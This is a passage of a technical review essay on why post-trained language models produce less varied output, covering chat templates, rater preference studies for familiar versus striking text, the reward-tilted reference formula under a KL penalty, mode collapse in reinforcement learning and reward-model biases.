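They gave five tuned models the same requests with and without the template, on nine tasks. Removing the template increased variety in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task, including all 15 that involved stories. For WritingPrompts, it raised the average distance between stories by 18% to 37%. In one example, they asked a model 1,024 times for a random news item. The headlines were overwhelmingly about science with the template, but also covered subjects such as sport, health and politics without it.

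Replacing the markers with meaningless ones didn't help much. Even with the plain words "user" and "assistant", the outputs were less varied than with the bare request. A higher temperature increased variety with and without the template, but by less with it. In a story-writing test with a small Llama model on WritingPrompts, asking for creativity raised the distance only from 0.33 to 0.34, while removing the template raised it to 0.48.

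The likely reason is that the model saw these markers mostly in its fine-tuning examples. Without them, it probably falls back partly on what it learned in pretraining. If so, the template brings out the narrow distribution the model learned in post-training and isn't a separate cause of sameness.

Some of the extra variety may also be bad answers, since a tuned model follows instructions less well without its template. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the template, and its score on school mathematics fell from 39% to 24% when they removed the template. A copy they trained on the same examples without any template scored 44%. Its stories were 24% further apart on WritingPrompts than those of the model that used the template throughout, but only 9% and 4% further apart on two other story tasks. Training without the template may therefore add some variety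 without making the model worse, though the gain looks modest for some kinds of story.

Chat templates also complicate the comparison of training stages. Khoriaty and colleagues gave the base model bare prompts but used chat templates for the later checkpoints, so both the weights and the prompt format changed when they measured the drop in variety at SFT. Fortier and colleagues' experiment with opening phrases suggests that the prompt alone could have a large effect.

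Still, the template probably doesn't explain the whole drop. SFT roughly halved the distance between Olmo 3's stories on WritingPrompts, so undoing that would take a rise of about 100%. Yun and colleagues got a rise of only 18% to 37% on the same collection by removing the template. The two studies used different models, temperatures and embeddings, so the comparison is rough. A direct test would sample every checkpoint with and without the template.

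## Do human raters prefer familiar text or striking text?

The rater-preference hypothesis has two versions. In the familiarity version, raters like text that is easy to read and close to what they expected. They should then prefer the response to which a base model assigns higher probability, and preference training should strengthen the base model's existing habits. In the striking version, raters compare two responses quickly and choose the one that stands out for its vivid wording, drama or polish. Preference training should then add features that the base model rarely produces.

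For example, suppose a base model opens most sea stories with the weather and a few with a letter from a drowned man. Training on human ratings should make the weather openings more common if raters prefer familiar text, and the letter openings more common if they prefer striking text.

### The test for typicality bias

The main evidence that raters prefer familiar text comes from *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), in which Zhang, Yu and colleagues looked for typicality bias in HelpSteer, a public dataset. According to *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 raters in the United States scored responses one at a time on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Zhang and colleagues formed 6,874 pairs, each with two responses to the same prompt that had the same correctness rating. They then tested whether a base model assigned a higher probability to the response rated more helpful.

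Their model of a rating is

rating = true quality + α × log probability + noise

where α is the typicality weight. If α is zero, raters don't care how typical a response is. If it is positive, they reward typical text even when the quality is the same. In the test, the log probability was an average over the tokens of the response, so a long response didn't count as untypical just because of its length. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both with a standard error of 0.07.

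When two responses differ in typicality by one standard deviation, the odds that the more typical one has the higher helpfulness rating are 1.42 to 1 with Llama and 1.47 to 1 with GLM, or about 59% in both cases. Zhang and colleagues also report a rise of 17 to 19 percentage points, which is the effect of moving from one standard deviation below the rival response to one above it. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, α fell slightly, to between 0.46 and 0.49.

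They also checked four more datasets with five base models, using 2,500 pairs from each dataset. The base models assigned the preferred response a higher probability in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs. This is much weaker evidence, because most of these datasets have no separate correctness ratings and the check did not adjust for quality. Good responses may be more probable than bad ones for reasons unrelated to familiarity. Only two of the four datasets use human labels alone, since GPT-4 labeled one and another mixes human and automated labels.

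### Does equal correctness mean equal quality?

The α from HelpSteer measures a bias only if the paired responses were equally good, and equal correctness doesn't guarantee that. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes the dataset's successor, reports that helpfulness in the original correlated at 0.85 with correctness and 0.63 with coherence. Correctness therefore accounts for a little under three-quarters of the variation in helpfulness, and other qualities could explain much of the rest. If one of two correct responses rambles, a base model will probably give it a lower probability, and a rater who marks it down may simply be recognising bad writing.

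The probability the base model assigns to a response also depends on the prompt. HelpSteer's prompts average almost 2,500 characters, about five times the length of the responses, so many of them presumably include a passage to summarise or answer questions about. A response that stays close to the passage will tend to be both more probable and more helpful.

Researchers could test this by adding the dataset's coherence, complexity and verbosity ratings to the analysis. But that might overcorrect, because familiarity itself may make a text seem more coherent to raters. The true α is probably positive but smaller than 0.57. It may also differ for fiction, where correctness hardly applies.

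Zhang and colleagues also cite psychology research to support their hypothesis. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure (the mere-exposure effect) and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better (processing fluency). But much of this research isn't about prose. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) reviews the evidence on fluency, and most of the experiments it cites used visual material such as symbols and simple shapes.

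The psychological evidence for a preference for familiarity is also mixed. Zhang and colleagues cite a 1989 study by Meyers-Levy and Tybout for the idea that people readily accept what fits their expectations. But that study is best known for finding that people gave the highest ratings to new products that were moderately unusual for their category.

### From "delve" to "nuanced"

The best-known evidence that raters prefer striking text concerns single words. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate", that ChatGPT overused and that had suddenly become more common in biomedical abstracts. They listed seven possible causes: the pretraining text, the fine-tuning examples, the model's architecture, the choice of algorithms, an association between scientific prompts and certain words, human feedback, and settings such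 as temperature. The words were much rarer in Wikipedia, news text and older abstracts than in ChatGPT's output, which makes the pretraining text a less likely cause.

Their first rating experiment, with 201 people in India, was inconclusive. Overall, participants had no significant preference between abstracts with and without the 21 words. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, about 58% chose the other abstract, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI.

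For a larger experiment, Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, first looked for words that become more common in a model's output after pretraining. They gave the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts to two small models, Llama 3.2 Base and Instruct, and counted the words in the continuations. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the instruction-tuned model's. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9.

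The percentages are less precise than they look. The base model wrote 2.3 million words, so 0.6 per million means it used "nuanced" only once or twice, and one or two more uses would have roughly halved the increase. But the general pattern seems reliable. Of the 814 words that Llama Instruct used significantly more than Llama Base did, 813 were also more common in its text than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

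Juzek and Ward attribute the change to human feedback, but Llama Instruct also went through supervised fine-tuning. The comparison therefore shows which words post-training as a whole made more common, and the rating experiment is needed to test whether people like them.

For that experiment, they had GPT-4o reduce each of 50 abstracts to keywords and Llama Instruct write 500 new abstracts from each set. They removed abstracts that were too long or too short, or that contained one of the 21 notorious words, which left 8,710. They then scored each abstract by adding up the percentage increases of its words, so one "nuanced" counted for far more than several words with small increases. Finally, they paired abstracts of similar length written from the same keywords and chose the 30 pairs with the widest gaps in score.

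The 400 participants, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, came from countries where English is official or widely used, because technology companies often hire raters there. They read the two abstracts side by side and said which they preferred overall. Of the 4,039 ratings that Juzek and Ward kept, 52.4% favoured the abstract with more of the promoted words, and the rest favoured the other.

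### How strong is the 52.4% result?

Juzek and Ward report that this difference is highly significant, but their main test treats the 4,039 ratings as independent. The ratings cover only 30 pairs, and each participant rated up to 20 of them. A second analysis accounts for these repeated ratings, but its tiny p-value comes from testing whether the share differs from zero rather than from 50%. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 56%, which is compatible with no preference.

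"Nuanced", the word with the largest increase, also fits badly. Participants chose the high-scoring abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. These percentages and the overall result imply that about eight of the 30 pairs contained the word. Juzek and Ward hadn't planned this comparison, so it is only suggestive. They think participants may have disliked "nuanced" because it stood out, as "delve" had. If so, raters might have liked it when it was new, but the experiment can't show that.

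Another concern is that they excluded 187 participants, or 46.8%. Of these, 158 had failed to follow instructions hidden in the middle of the text, 18 had answered too fast, and 11 had rated too few pairs. Excluding people who click at random makes sense, because their answers pull the measured preference towards 50%. But Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried raters use certain words as a shortcut for judging quality, and people who skim are likely to miss a hidden instruction. The exclusions may therefore have removed the participants most likely to show the effect. It is unclear whether the raters who help train commercial models are more like the participants who were kept or those who were excluded.

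The choice of participants makes the experiment more realistic, but without a comparison group from elsewhere, it can't show whether African raters like these words more than, say, HelpSteer's American raters do. The 2024 study found no sign that the words were especially common in any regional variety of English. Most participants probably don't read biomedical abstracts regularly, so they may have relied on style more than they would with a story.

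### Can text be both familiar and striking?

A word can be rare in English overall and still be expected in its genre. "Nuanced" is uncommon, but it is one of the likelier next words in an academic sentence that begins "These findings call for a more".

The typicality test is also poor at detecting a preference for a few showy words, because it averages log probability over the whole response. Suppose two 100-token responses are identical except for three tokens, each a tenth as probable in one response as in the other. Their average log probabilities differ by only 0.07. With an α of 0.57, raters would choose the plainer response about 51% of the time, and even a slight liking for the three unusual words would reverse that. The same raters could therefore prefer predictable text overall and showy words within it.

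Calculating a base model's probabilities for Juzek and Ward's 30 pairs of abstracts, which are public, could separate the two preferences. Familiarity could explain both sets of results if the abstracts with more promoted words were also more probable. If participants chose those abstracts even though they were less probable, striking words would have an appeal of their own.

In an earlier study, Juzek and Ward compared Llama 2's uncertainty per word on abstracts written by ChatGPT and by humans. The base model's uncertainty was almost the same for ChatGPT's abstracts (1.63) as for human ones (1.62). This hints that AI-written abstracts aren't simply more typical than human ones, because a base model should be less uncertain about more typical text. The chat version's uncertainty was lower for ChatGPT's abstracts (0.89 compared with 1.05). Their measure isn't the log probability that Zhang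 and colleagues used, so the two studies are only roughly comparable.

Larger preference datasets contain signs that raters like both familiar and striking text. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used software to find features that differed between paired responses, then estimated how each feature was related to the vote when length was held equal. On LMArena, a website where the public votes between two models' answers, headings, lists and bold type were associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher. In another dataset, Community Alignment, recommending off-the-beaten-path options was associated with a win rate 7 points lower. So LMArena voters liked polished presentation, and Community Alignment raters liked conventional content. These correlations come from two different groups of people, but one person could have both preferences.

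*compar:IA* (2026), which describes a similar voting site run by the French government, warns that the style of an answer can sway votes. It also cites evidence that the opening of a response has a disproportionate influence, as we would expect if people who compare answers quickly prefer striking text.

The two explanations do lead to different predictions about features that a base model rarely produces. For example, when Heuser had Llama 3.1 continue postwar poems, the instruction-tuned model rhymed far more often than the base model. If raters preferred text typical of the base model, tuning should have made rhyme even rarer. The increase could have come from raters who found rhyme impressive, but it may not have come from raters at all.

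But text that is typical for a base model may not be typical for a reader. After five lines of modern verse, a base model gives high probability to similar lines, whereas a rater who knows poetry mainly from songs and greeting cards may expect rhyme. A defender of the familiarity version could therefore argue that rhyme is familiar to raters. To test that, researchers would have to ask raters how familiar the text is to them, because a base model's probabilities wouldn't measure this.

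### Novice and expert readers

Experiments with fiction also suggest that the tastes for familiar and striking text go together. Klinge and colleagues took ten very short stories that had won competition prizes and had GPT-4o reduce each to a premise and write a new story from it. They showed the pairs to 101 people without saying who had written which. In 67% of the 505 votes, people enjoyed the AI story more.

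The researchers were mainly interested in kitsch, and each participant chose one of four definitions of it before rating the stories. Among the 35 people who defined kitsch as emotionally charged content, 85% of votes for the kitschier story went to the AI story. Among the 17 who defined it as easy to read and understand, 71% of votes did. People in this second group had an 80% chance of enjoying the AI story more when they judged it easier, compared with 52% when they judged the human story easier.

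This fits the familiarity version, though people may also have called a story easy because they had enjoyed it. The AI stories also had strong emotion, which fits the striking version. In one, a drunk father clutches his dead daughter's toy lion, which is both dramatic and conventional. The 67% is a rough figure because it comes from only ten pairs and one model. Klinge and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Porter and Machery, in which non-expert readers liked ChatGPT's poems better than real poets' work, apparently because the AI poems were more straightforward.

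Expert readers seem to judge differently. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and three AI models to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 celebrated authors. None of the judges knew which excerpts came from AI. Of these judges, 28 had or were studying for a graduate degree in creative writing, and the other 516 had a college education.

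The paper describes the experts as preferring the human excerpts six- to eightfold. That overstates the difference, because its odds ratios are the squares of ordinary odds, as a comparison with its own percentages shows. Converted to percentages, the results for writing quality are:

| Excerpts by AI | Experts choosing AI | General readers choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted with instructions and examples | about 27% | about 57% |
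| Fine-tuned on the author's complete works | 58% | 70% |

If most raters are more like the general readers, the first row could explain how preference training gives models a style that experts dislike. But in the second row, general readers chose the AI excerpts more often after fine-tuning had removed many of the clichés. They seem more likely to have tolerated clichés than to have wanted them, and to have liked something else about the writing. However, fine-tuning changed more than the clichés, and the researchers fine-tuned only ChatGPT. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which reports a similar reversal, suggests that fine-tuning also removes awkward phrasing and overly ornamental language. Experts may therefore have been objecting to both familiar and striking text.

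General readers also agreed with one another much less than the experts did. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For writing quality in the prompted condition, Chakrabarty and colleagues found a kappa of 0.41 among the experts and 0.08 among the general readers. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) warns that when agreement is this close to chance, a majority vote depends heavily on who took part. With thousands of ratings, though, individual tastes largely cancel out, and a small shared preference can remain. A model trained on these ratings could learn that preference even though any two readers would often disagree.

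The division into experts and novices is only approximate. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) grouped readers by the story features that predicted their choices. It found patterns that matched expertise, but noted that the boundary depends on the dataset.

How people read could also matter, since the idea that raters prefer striking text is about quick comparisons. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine* (2026) asked keen readers of fiction to judge human and AI translations, both as long excerpts and in short passages side by side. They preferred the human version in 19 of 30 judgements of the long excerpts (63%) and in 522 of 772 comparisons of short passages (68%). Only the second result was statistically significant, but the percentages are close, so reading side by side didn't noticeably help the AI. The test is limited because a translator can't add drama to the plot.

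### Judging one response or a whole set

Whether raters prefer familiar or striking text, ordinary ratings don't measure how similar a model's responses are to one another. Suppose raters give a typical lighthouse story 8 out of 10 and a typical school-play story 7. Ten lighthouse stories average 8, while five of each average 7.5. Someone who read all ten might well prefer the mixed set, but the ratings can't reflect that, because a lighthouse story gets an 8 whatever the other nine are about.

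Comparing responses in pairs doesn't solve the problem. Movva and colleagues point out that a dataset can measure a preference only for features that differ between the two responses. If both stories have a lighthouse, the rater's vote carries no information about lighthouses. If only one has a lighthouse, the vote can show whether the rater liked that story better, but not whether the rater would still like the setting after reading it 50 times.

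Raters who read many responses may tire of a pattern and start to mark it down, as some participants may have done with "delve". But this would teach the model to avoid that pattern without teaching it to vary its responses. It could then settle on another pattern, as the models did when Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned their most common names.

People have to judge sets of responses to record a preference for variety. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), for example, annotators first rated the quality of each response, then compared two groups of three and chose the more varied group, with separate questions about content and style.

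However, groups of three reveal only the strongest patterns. If half of a model's stories have a lighthouse, a random group of three will include at least two lighthouse stories 50% of the time. If a fifth of its stories have a hero called Elias, the name will appear in at least two of the three only about 10% of the time. Larger groups would reveal more patterns, but annotators would have to read many more stories for each judgement.

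## How can a slight preference produce a narrow range of outputs?

Researchers have measured only small preferences in raters: 52.4% for Juzek and Ward's promoted words, and about 59% for the more typical response in the data Zhang and colleagues analysed. A model that copied these preferences would produce a favourite genre only slightly more often than its rivals. Preference training instead looks for the distribution with the highest score, and a small difference in score can mean a very large difference in probability.

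### The best distribution under a KL penalty

In RLHF with a KL penalty, the training algorithm tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL

where KL measures how far the model has moved from the reference model. To calculate it, we take the natural logarithm of (new probability / reference probability) for each response, then average over the responses the model now gives. A response that has become twice as likely contributes ln 2, or 0.69. The weight β sets the price of moving.

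To find the best distribution, imagine shifting a tiny amount of probability from one response to another. Extra probability on a response earns that response's reward, but it also adds β × (ln(new/reference) + 1) to the penalty. If one response offered a better return than another, shifting probability towards it would raise the total. At the optimum, the return must therefore be the same for every response:

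reward − β × ln(new / reference) = constant

Solving this for the new probability gives

new probability = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. A good name for the result, from the RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, is the "reward-tilted reference". DPO starts from the same formula, so the argument isn't limited to reinforcement learning.

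*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof that no other distribution does as well as the tilted one. The quantity being maximised equals β × (ln Z − D), where D is the KL divergence between the model's distribution and the tilted one. D is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise.

If we compare only two responses, Z cancels out:

new odds = reference odds × exp(reward gap / β)

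Because the gap is divided by β in an exponent, lowering β sharply increases the gap's effect on the odds. A gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 at β = 0.1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.01. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes β = 0.001 as a common setting, at which the factor is more than 10^43.

### When raters like familiar text

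Zhang and colleagues treat a rating as true quality plus α times the log probability of the response under the base model, which they also use as the reference model. If we put this into the formula, the typicality term becomes exp(α × ln(reference probability) / β), which is the reference probability raised to the power α/β. The response already had its reference probability once, so

new probability ∝ (reference probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

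When several responses are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. Zhang and colleagues compare this to lowering the temperature, with 1 + α/β in the role of 1/T. However, the power applies to the probability of a whole response, whereas temperature applies to one token at a time.

Suppose a model has only three possible responses, all equally good, with reference shares of 50, 30 and 20%. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the power is 6.7. Raising each share to that power and rescaling gives about 97, 3 and 0.2%. The effective number of responses, by the entropy formula, falls from 2.8 to 1.2, even though the raters used familiarity only to choose between responses they considered equally good.

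This example shows how the mechanism works, but its numbers aren't estimates for a real model. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the total for the whole response. For responses of 100 tokens each, the total is 100 times the average, so the same preference gives an α of only 0.0057. The power is then 1.06 and the shares barely change, to 51, 30 and 19%. For the power to be 6.7 again, β would have to be 0.001. The estimate of α also comes from people's helpfulness ratings, and a developer's reward model may use a very different scale. Typicality bias could therefore cause anything from negligible to almost total narrowing, depending on numbers that most developers don't publish.

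### When raters like a rare genre

Now suppose raters like a striking genre that makes up 5% of the reference model's stories, and its stories score 0.3 higher than the rest. At β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the genre's odds by e^3, or about 20. The odds rise from 1:19 to slightly better than even, so the genre's share becomes about 51%. At β = 0.05, it would be about 95%.

GX-Chen and colleagues show that a rarer response overtakes a more common one exactly when the reward gap exceeds β times the logarithm of the ratio between their reference probabilities. Here that threshold is 0.1 × ln 19, or 0.29, just below the reward gap of 0.3. They tested this in a small simulation with two good answers, where the rarer one had a reward of 1 and the more common one 0.75. By the formula, the rarer answer should overtake the other when β falls below 0.132, and in the simulation it did so between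 0.15 and 0.10.

### What a 52.4% preference is worth

Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that a rater picks A over B is e^(reward of A) / (e^(reward of A) + e^(reward of B)). The reward gap is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds that the rater picks A. A preference of 52.4% means odds of 52.4 to 47.6, so the gap is 0.096. The table shows how this gap would change the frequency of a theme that the reference model uses in 1% of its stories.

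| β | Odds multiplied by | New share of a 1% theme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.6% |
| 0.01 | about 15,000 | 99.3% |

By the same calculation, for a theme such as lighthouses to rise from 1% of stories to half, raters would have to prefer it 61% of the time at β = 0.1, but only 51% of the time at β = 0.01. A preference too small for most experiments to detect could therefore be enough to cause this increase.

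The same arithmetic amplifies uncertainty. The confidence interval for the 52.4% runs from about 49% to 56%. At β = 0.1, the lower end would multiply the odds by 0.67 and the upper end by 11. So we can't tell from the experiment whether training on those raters' choices would make the promoted words rarer or much more common. A preference that appeared in the data by chance would have the same effect as a real one.

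### Does the base model's ranking survive?

If raters only like familiar text, fine-tuning raises each response's reference probability to a power, which widens the gaps between responses but can't change their order. The order can change if raters like striking text, and a response with a low reference probability can then become the most likely.

Heuser's Llama 3.1 results show such a reversal. The share of continuations of postwar poems that rhymed rose from about 10% to about 60%, which multiplies the odds of rhyme by 13.5. If preference training alone caused this, a reward gap of 0.26 would be enough at β = 0.1, which corresponds to raters choosing the rhymed version 56% or 57% of the time.

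This test may not work for genres, because the formula preserves the ranking of individual responses but not necessarily that of groups of responses. Suppose fantasy makes up 50% of the reference model's output, spread evenly over 1,000 different stories, and fables make up 30%, spread evenly over only 100. Each fable is then six times as likely as each fantasy story. If we square all the probabilities and rescale them to add up to 1, fables become more than three times as common as fantasy stories, although the ranking of individual stories stays the same. A preference for familiar text can therefore make a formulaic genre overtake one that was more common but more varied.

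Short answers such as numbers or single words avoid this problem. For stories, researchers could take a fixed set of equally good ones and calculate the probability of each under the model before and after preference training. If typicality were the only influence, plotting the log probabilities after training against those before would give a straight line with a slope of 1 + α/β. Stories well above the line would have some other quality that the reward favoured.

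### Doesn't the KL penalty prevent collapse?

A KL penalty keeps every response's probability above zero, since exp(reward/β) is never zero, but that probability can still be negligible. In the example with three responses, the least common one ends up at 0.2%, so a user would have to send the request about 330 times to have an even chance of seeing it. A nonzero probability therefore doesn't guarantee variety in practice, although some researchers argue that it prevents mode collapse (for example, Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025, in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*).

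The penalty for narrowing the outputs is also surprisingly small. Dymetman shows that if a model gives only responses of one kind, while keeping their relative probabilities, its KL divergence from the reference model is −ln(the reference share of that kind). If 1% of the reference model's stories have a lighthouse, writing only lighthouse stories gives a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6. For a 500-token story, that is less than 0.01 per token. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.46, which a modest reward advantage would outweigh. A developer who monitors the average KL per token might not notice that the model has lost every other setting.

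### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call it "preference collapse" when a model virtually ignores a minority preference. If 51% of raters prefer one response and 49% prefer another, a model trained without a penalty will always give the first. They think a model should match its raters' preferences, recommending apples 70% of the time if 70% of people prefer apples and 30% prefer oranges.

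In the formula, this happens only if β is 1 and the reference model gives both responses equal probability. Suppose β is 1 but the reference model recommends apples 10% of the time. Multiplying its odds of 10:90 by the preference odds of 70:30 gives apples a share of 21%, although most people prefer them. The bias comes from the reference model, so a perfect reward model wouldn't remove it.

It is unclear whether models should match raters in this way. A 51:49 split may mean that two groups strongly disagree, or that almost nobody cares which response they get. For stories, indifference is more likely. In that case both responses are fine, and the problem is that users only ever see one.

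The experimental evidence is also hard to interpret. Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of responses from reference models based on Llama 2 and OPT, and found that one of the two usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suggest response length as a possible cause, because a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which usually makes a long response far less likely than a short one. Two lighthouse stories of different lengths would give the same result, so it is weak evidence that the model favours one idea.

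Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability across responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model. With Llama 2 at β = 1, the gap between the model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57. But matching raters' preferences more closely evidently didn't make the outputs more varied, since entropy, their measure of diversity, fell from 1.05 to 0.79. The average response also more than doubled in length.

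### Can models narrow when the rewards are equal?

When a program checks the answers, every correct one usually gets a reward of 1 and every wrong one 0. The formula then predicts no narrowing among correct answers, because equal rewards leave the odds between them unchanged at any β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure, since a correct answer that was rare stays rare. *SAGE* (2026) makes a similar complaint about unusual ways of solving a problem. The criticism is fair if the aim is to discover new solutions, but keeping the reference model's mix is not a loss of variety. The phrase "designed to mode collapse" fits unequal rewards much better.

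In practice, models narrow even when the rewards are equal. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. When the researchers gave the less likely number a small bonus, calculated from the formula to make the two equally common, many runs kept both. But under the formula, the ordinary runs should have kept their original odds, so something in the training process must have pushed them further towards one number.

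Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer one explanation. An algorithm that learns from its own samples sees common responses more often, so it reinforces them more. In a simplified model where training adjusts a separate score for each response, they show that

rate of change of ln(pA / pB) = pA × (rA − average) − pB × (rB − average)

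where p is a response's current probability, r is its reward and "average" is the model's current average reward. If A and B have equal, above-average rewards, the one that is already more common grows faster.

For example, suppose a model gives good response A 30% of the time and good response B 20% of the time, and no rater prefers A to B. The other 50% of the time, it gives a bad response with a reward of zero. Without a KL penalty, their equation implies that by the time the bad response is down to 1%, A has risen to about 82% and B has fallen to 17%. When the bad response is down to 0.1%, A is at about 93% and B is at about 7%.

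If all the responses have the same reward, each reward equals the average and nothing changes, so Sinha and colleagues go too far in calling collapse inevitable even with equal rewards. The effect requires some worse responses, and it slows down as they disappear. A KL penalty also pulls the odds back towards their original values, which the researchers partly acknowledge when they say that it opposes the pressure towards collapse and needs careful tuning. But real training has plenty of bad responses at the start, when that pressure is strongest.

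Dymetman gives a second explanation, which applies even with a KL penalty. As the penalty's weight, β, shrinks, the ideal solution for right-or-wrong rewards approaches the base model with its wrong answers removed. A real model may be unable to represent that distribution exactly, because removing wrong answers requires consistent adjustments at every branch of every possible response. Memorising one correct answer is much easier, and when β is small, the reward for being correct outweighs the penalty for moving away from the base model.

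Dymetman showed this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, that counted as correct if the first and last tokens matched. The model could look back only one token, so it couldn't check the first token when choosing the last. At β = 0.2, 97% of its outputs were 000, 111 or 222. At β = 0.1, 97% were 000 alone, and at β = 0.01, 99.6% were. The ideal solution would have given about half its probability to the six correct sequences that the model rarely produced.

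This toy model is far more limited than a modern language model, which can use thousands of tokens of context, and its limits made some loss unavoidable. The version that best covered all the correct sequences was right only 39% of the time, barely better than the 35% it started with. But Dymetman also tried a model that could represent the ideal solution, and it still collapsed at small β when trained directly from the base model. Starting from a solution trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, so the result depends on the path training takes as well as the solution it aims for.

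### The direction of the divergence

Other researchers attribute lost diversity to reverse KL divergence, the usual choice. Reverse KL averages over the model's own responses, so it penalizes a model only slightly for leaving out part of its target. Forward KL averages over the target's responses, so it penalizes omissions heavily. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, as do Li, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Mode Collapse*. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) also recommends looking at alternatives to reverse KL.

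GX-Chen and colleagues disagree that the direction of the KL divergence is the main cause. A model flexible enough to match its target exactly would reach the same distribution in either direction, and if that target is narrow, the outputs will be too. They also point out that replacing the penalty with a forward KL towards the reference model isn't the same as minimising the forward KL to the target. This replacement also failed in their experiments.

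These positions can be reconciled by considering the rewards and β. The target is narrow when rewards differ and β is small, and the direction then hardly matters. If many responses have equal rewards, the target is broad, and the direction affects how much of it an imperfect model covers. Stories scored by a reward model seem closer to the first case, because the reward model rarely gives two stories exactly the same score.

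### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes the end point of perfect training, but developers usually stop earlier. Xiao and colleagues mention early stopping as a common way to limit the bias. Stopping early should leave a model closer to its reference than the formula predicts.

The reference model is also usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, but Zhang and colleagues' derivation uses the base model for both the penalty and the measure of typicality. If the two models differ, the result is no longer a simple power of one distribution, and the comparison should use the fine-tuned model's ranking. Supervised fine-tuning can also greatly increase the effect of a slight preference. At β = 0.1, raising a theme from 1% of stories to half takes a 61% preference, but if fine-tuning has already raised it to 20%, a preference of 53% or 54% is enough.

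Some algorithms adjust the rewards before using them. GRPO, a common method for training reasoning models, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If half the responses score 0.50 and the other half 0.51, the adjusted rewards are about −1 and +1, the same as if the scores had been 0 and 1. A trivial difference can therefore have as much influence as a large one. GRPO also clips large updates, which limits how far the model moves at each step. GX-Chen and colleagues cite evidence that GRPO may have been estimating forward KL by mistake. According to Dymetman, some recent recipes drop the KL penalty altogether, so there is no β to put into the formula.

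Training can stop well short of the collapse the formula predicts, at least for a small model in a short run. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on chatbot requests, with responses scored by a reward model, then tested it on creative questions. With GRPO, the average reward on the training task rose from 10.9 to 14.8. Diversity measured by embeddings fell by only about an eighth, from 0.220 to 0.193, and the number of distinct kinds of answer hardly changed, from 4.01 to 3.96. Their own method raised that number to between 4.1 and 4.6 but didn't restore the embedding diversity.

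## What do reward models and automated judges favour?

Preference training amplifies whatever the scorer rewards, even if people don't prefer it, and models now produce many of the scores. A reward model rates responses that no person reads. An automated judge is a general-purpose language model that developers use to compare two responses or to mark one against a list of criteria. Sometimes a judge also produces the preference data, as a GPT model did for part of Olmo 3's data.

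A reward model that gives lighthouse stories high scores may have copied a human preference, exaggerated it, or picked up a preference that no rater had. To find out which, researchers need to compare its scores with human ratings of the same responses.

### Changing one feature at a time

A matched-pair test checks whether a scorer favours a feature by comparing two versions of one response that differ only in that feature. For example, a researcher could change the lighthouse in a story to a bus depot, keep the plot and length the same, and see which version scores higher. Comparing the average scores of stories with and without a lighthouse isn't enough, because the two groups may differ in other ways, such as length. If the lighthouse version wins most of the pairs but human readers are evenly split, the scorer favours lighthouses and the readers don't.

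The rewriting is the hard part, because the language models that usually do it tend to change other things as well, such as sentence rhythm. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that corrects for this by rewriting twice. A model first adds the feature to a response, then rewrites the result to remove it. The paper compares these two rewritten versions, which both contain whatever the rewriting model tends to add.

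### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case of a reward creating a verbal habit. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. The company didn't find this alarming at the time, but mentions of the creatures increased again with GPT-5.4.

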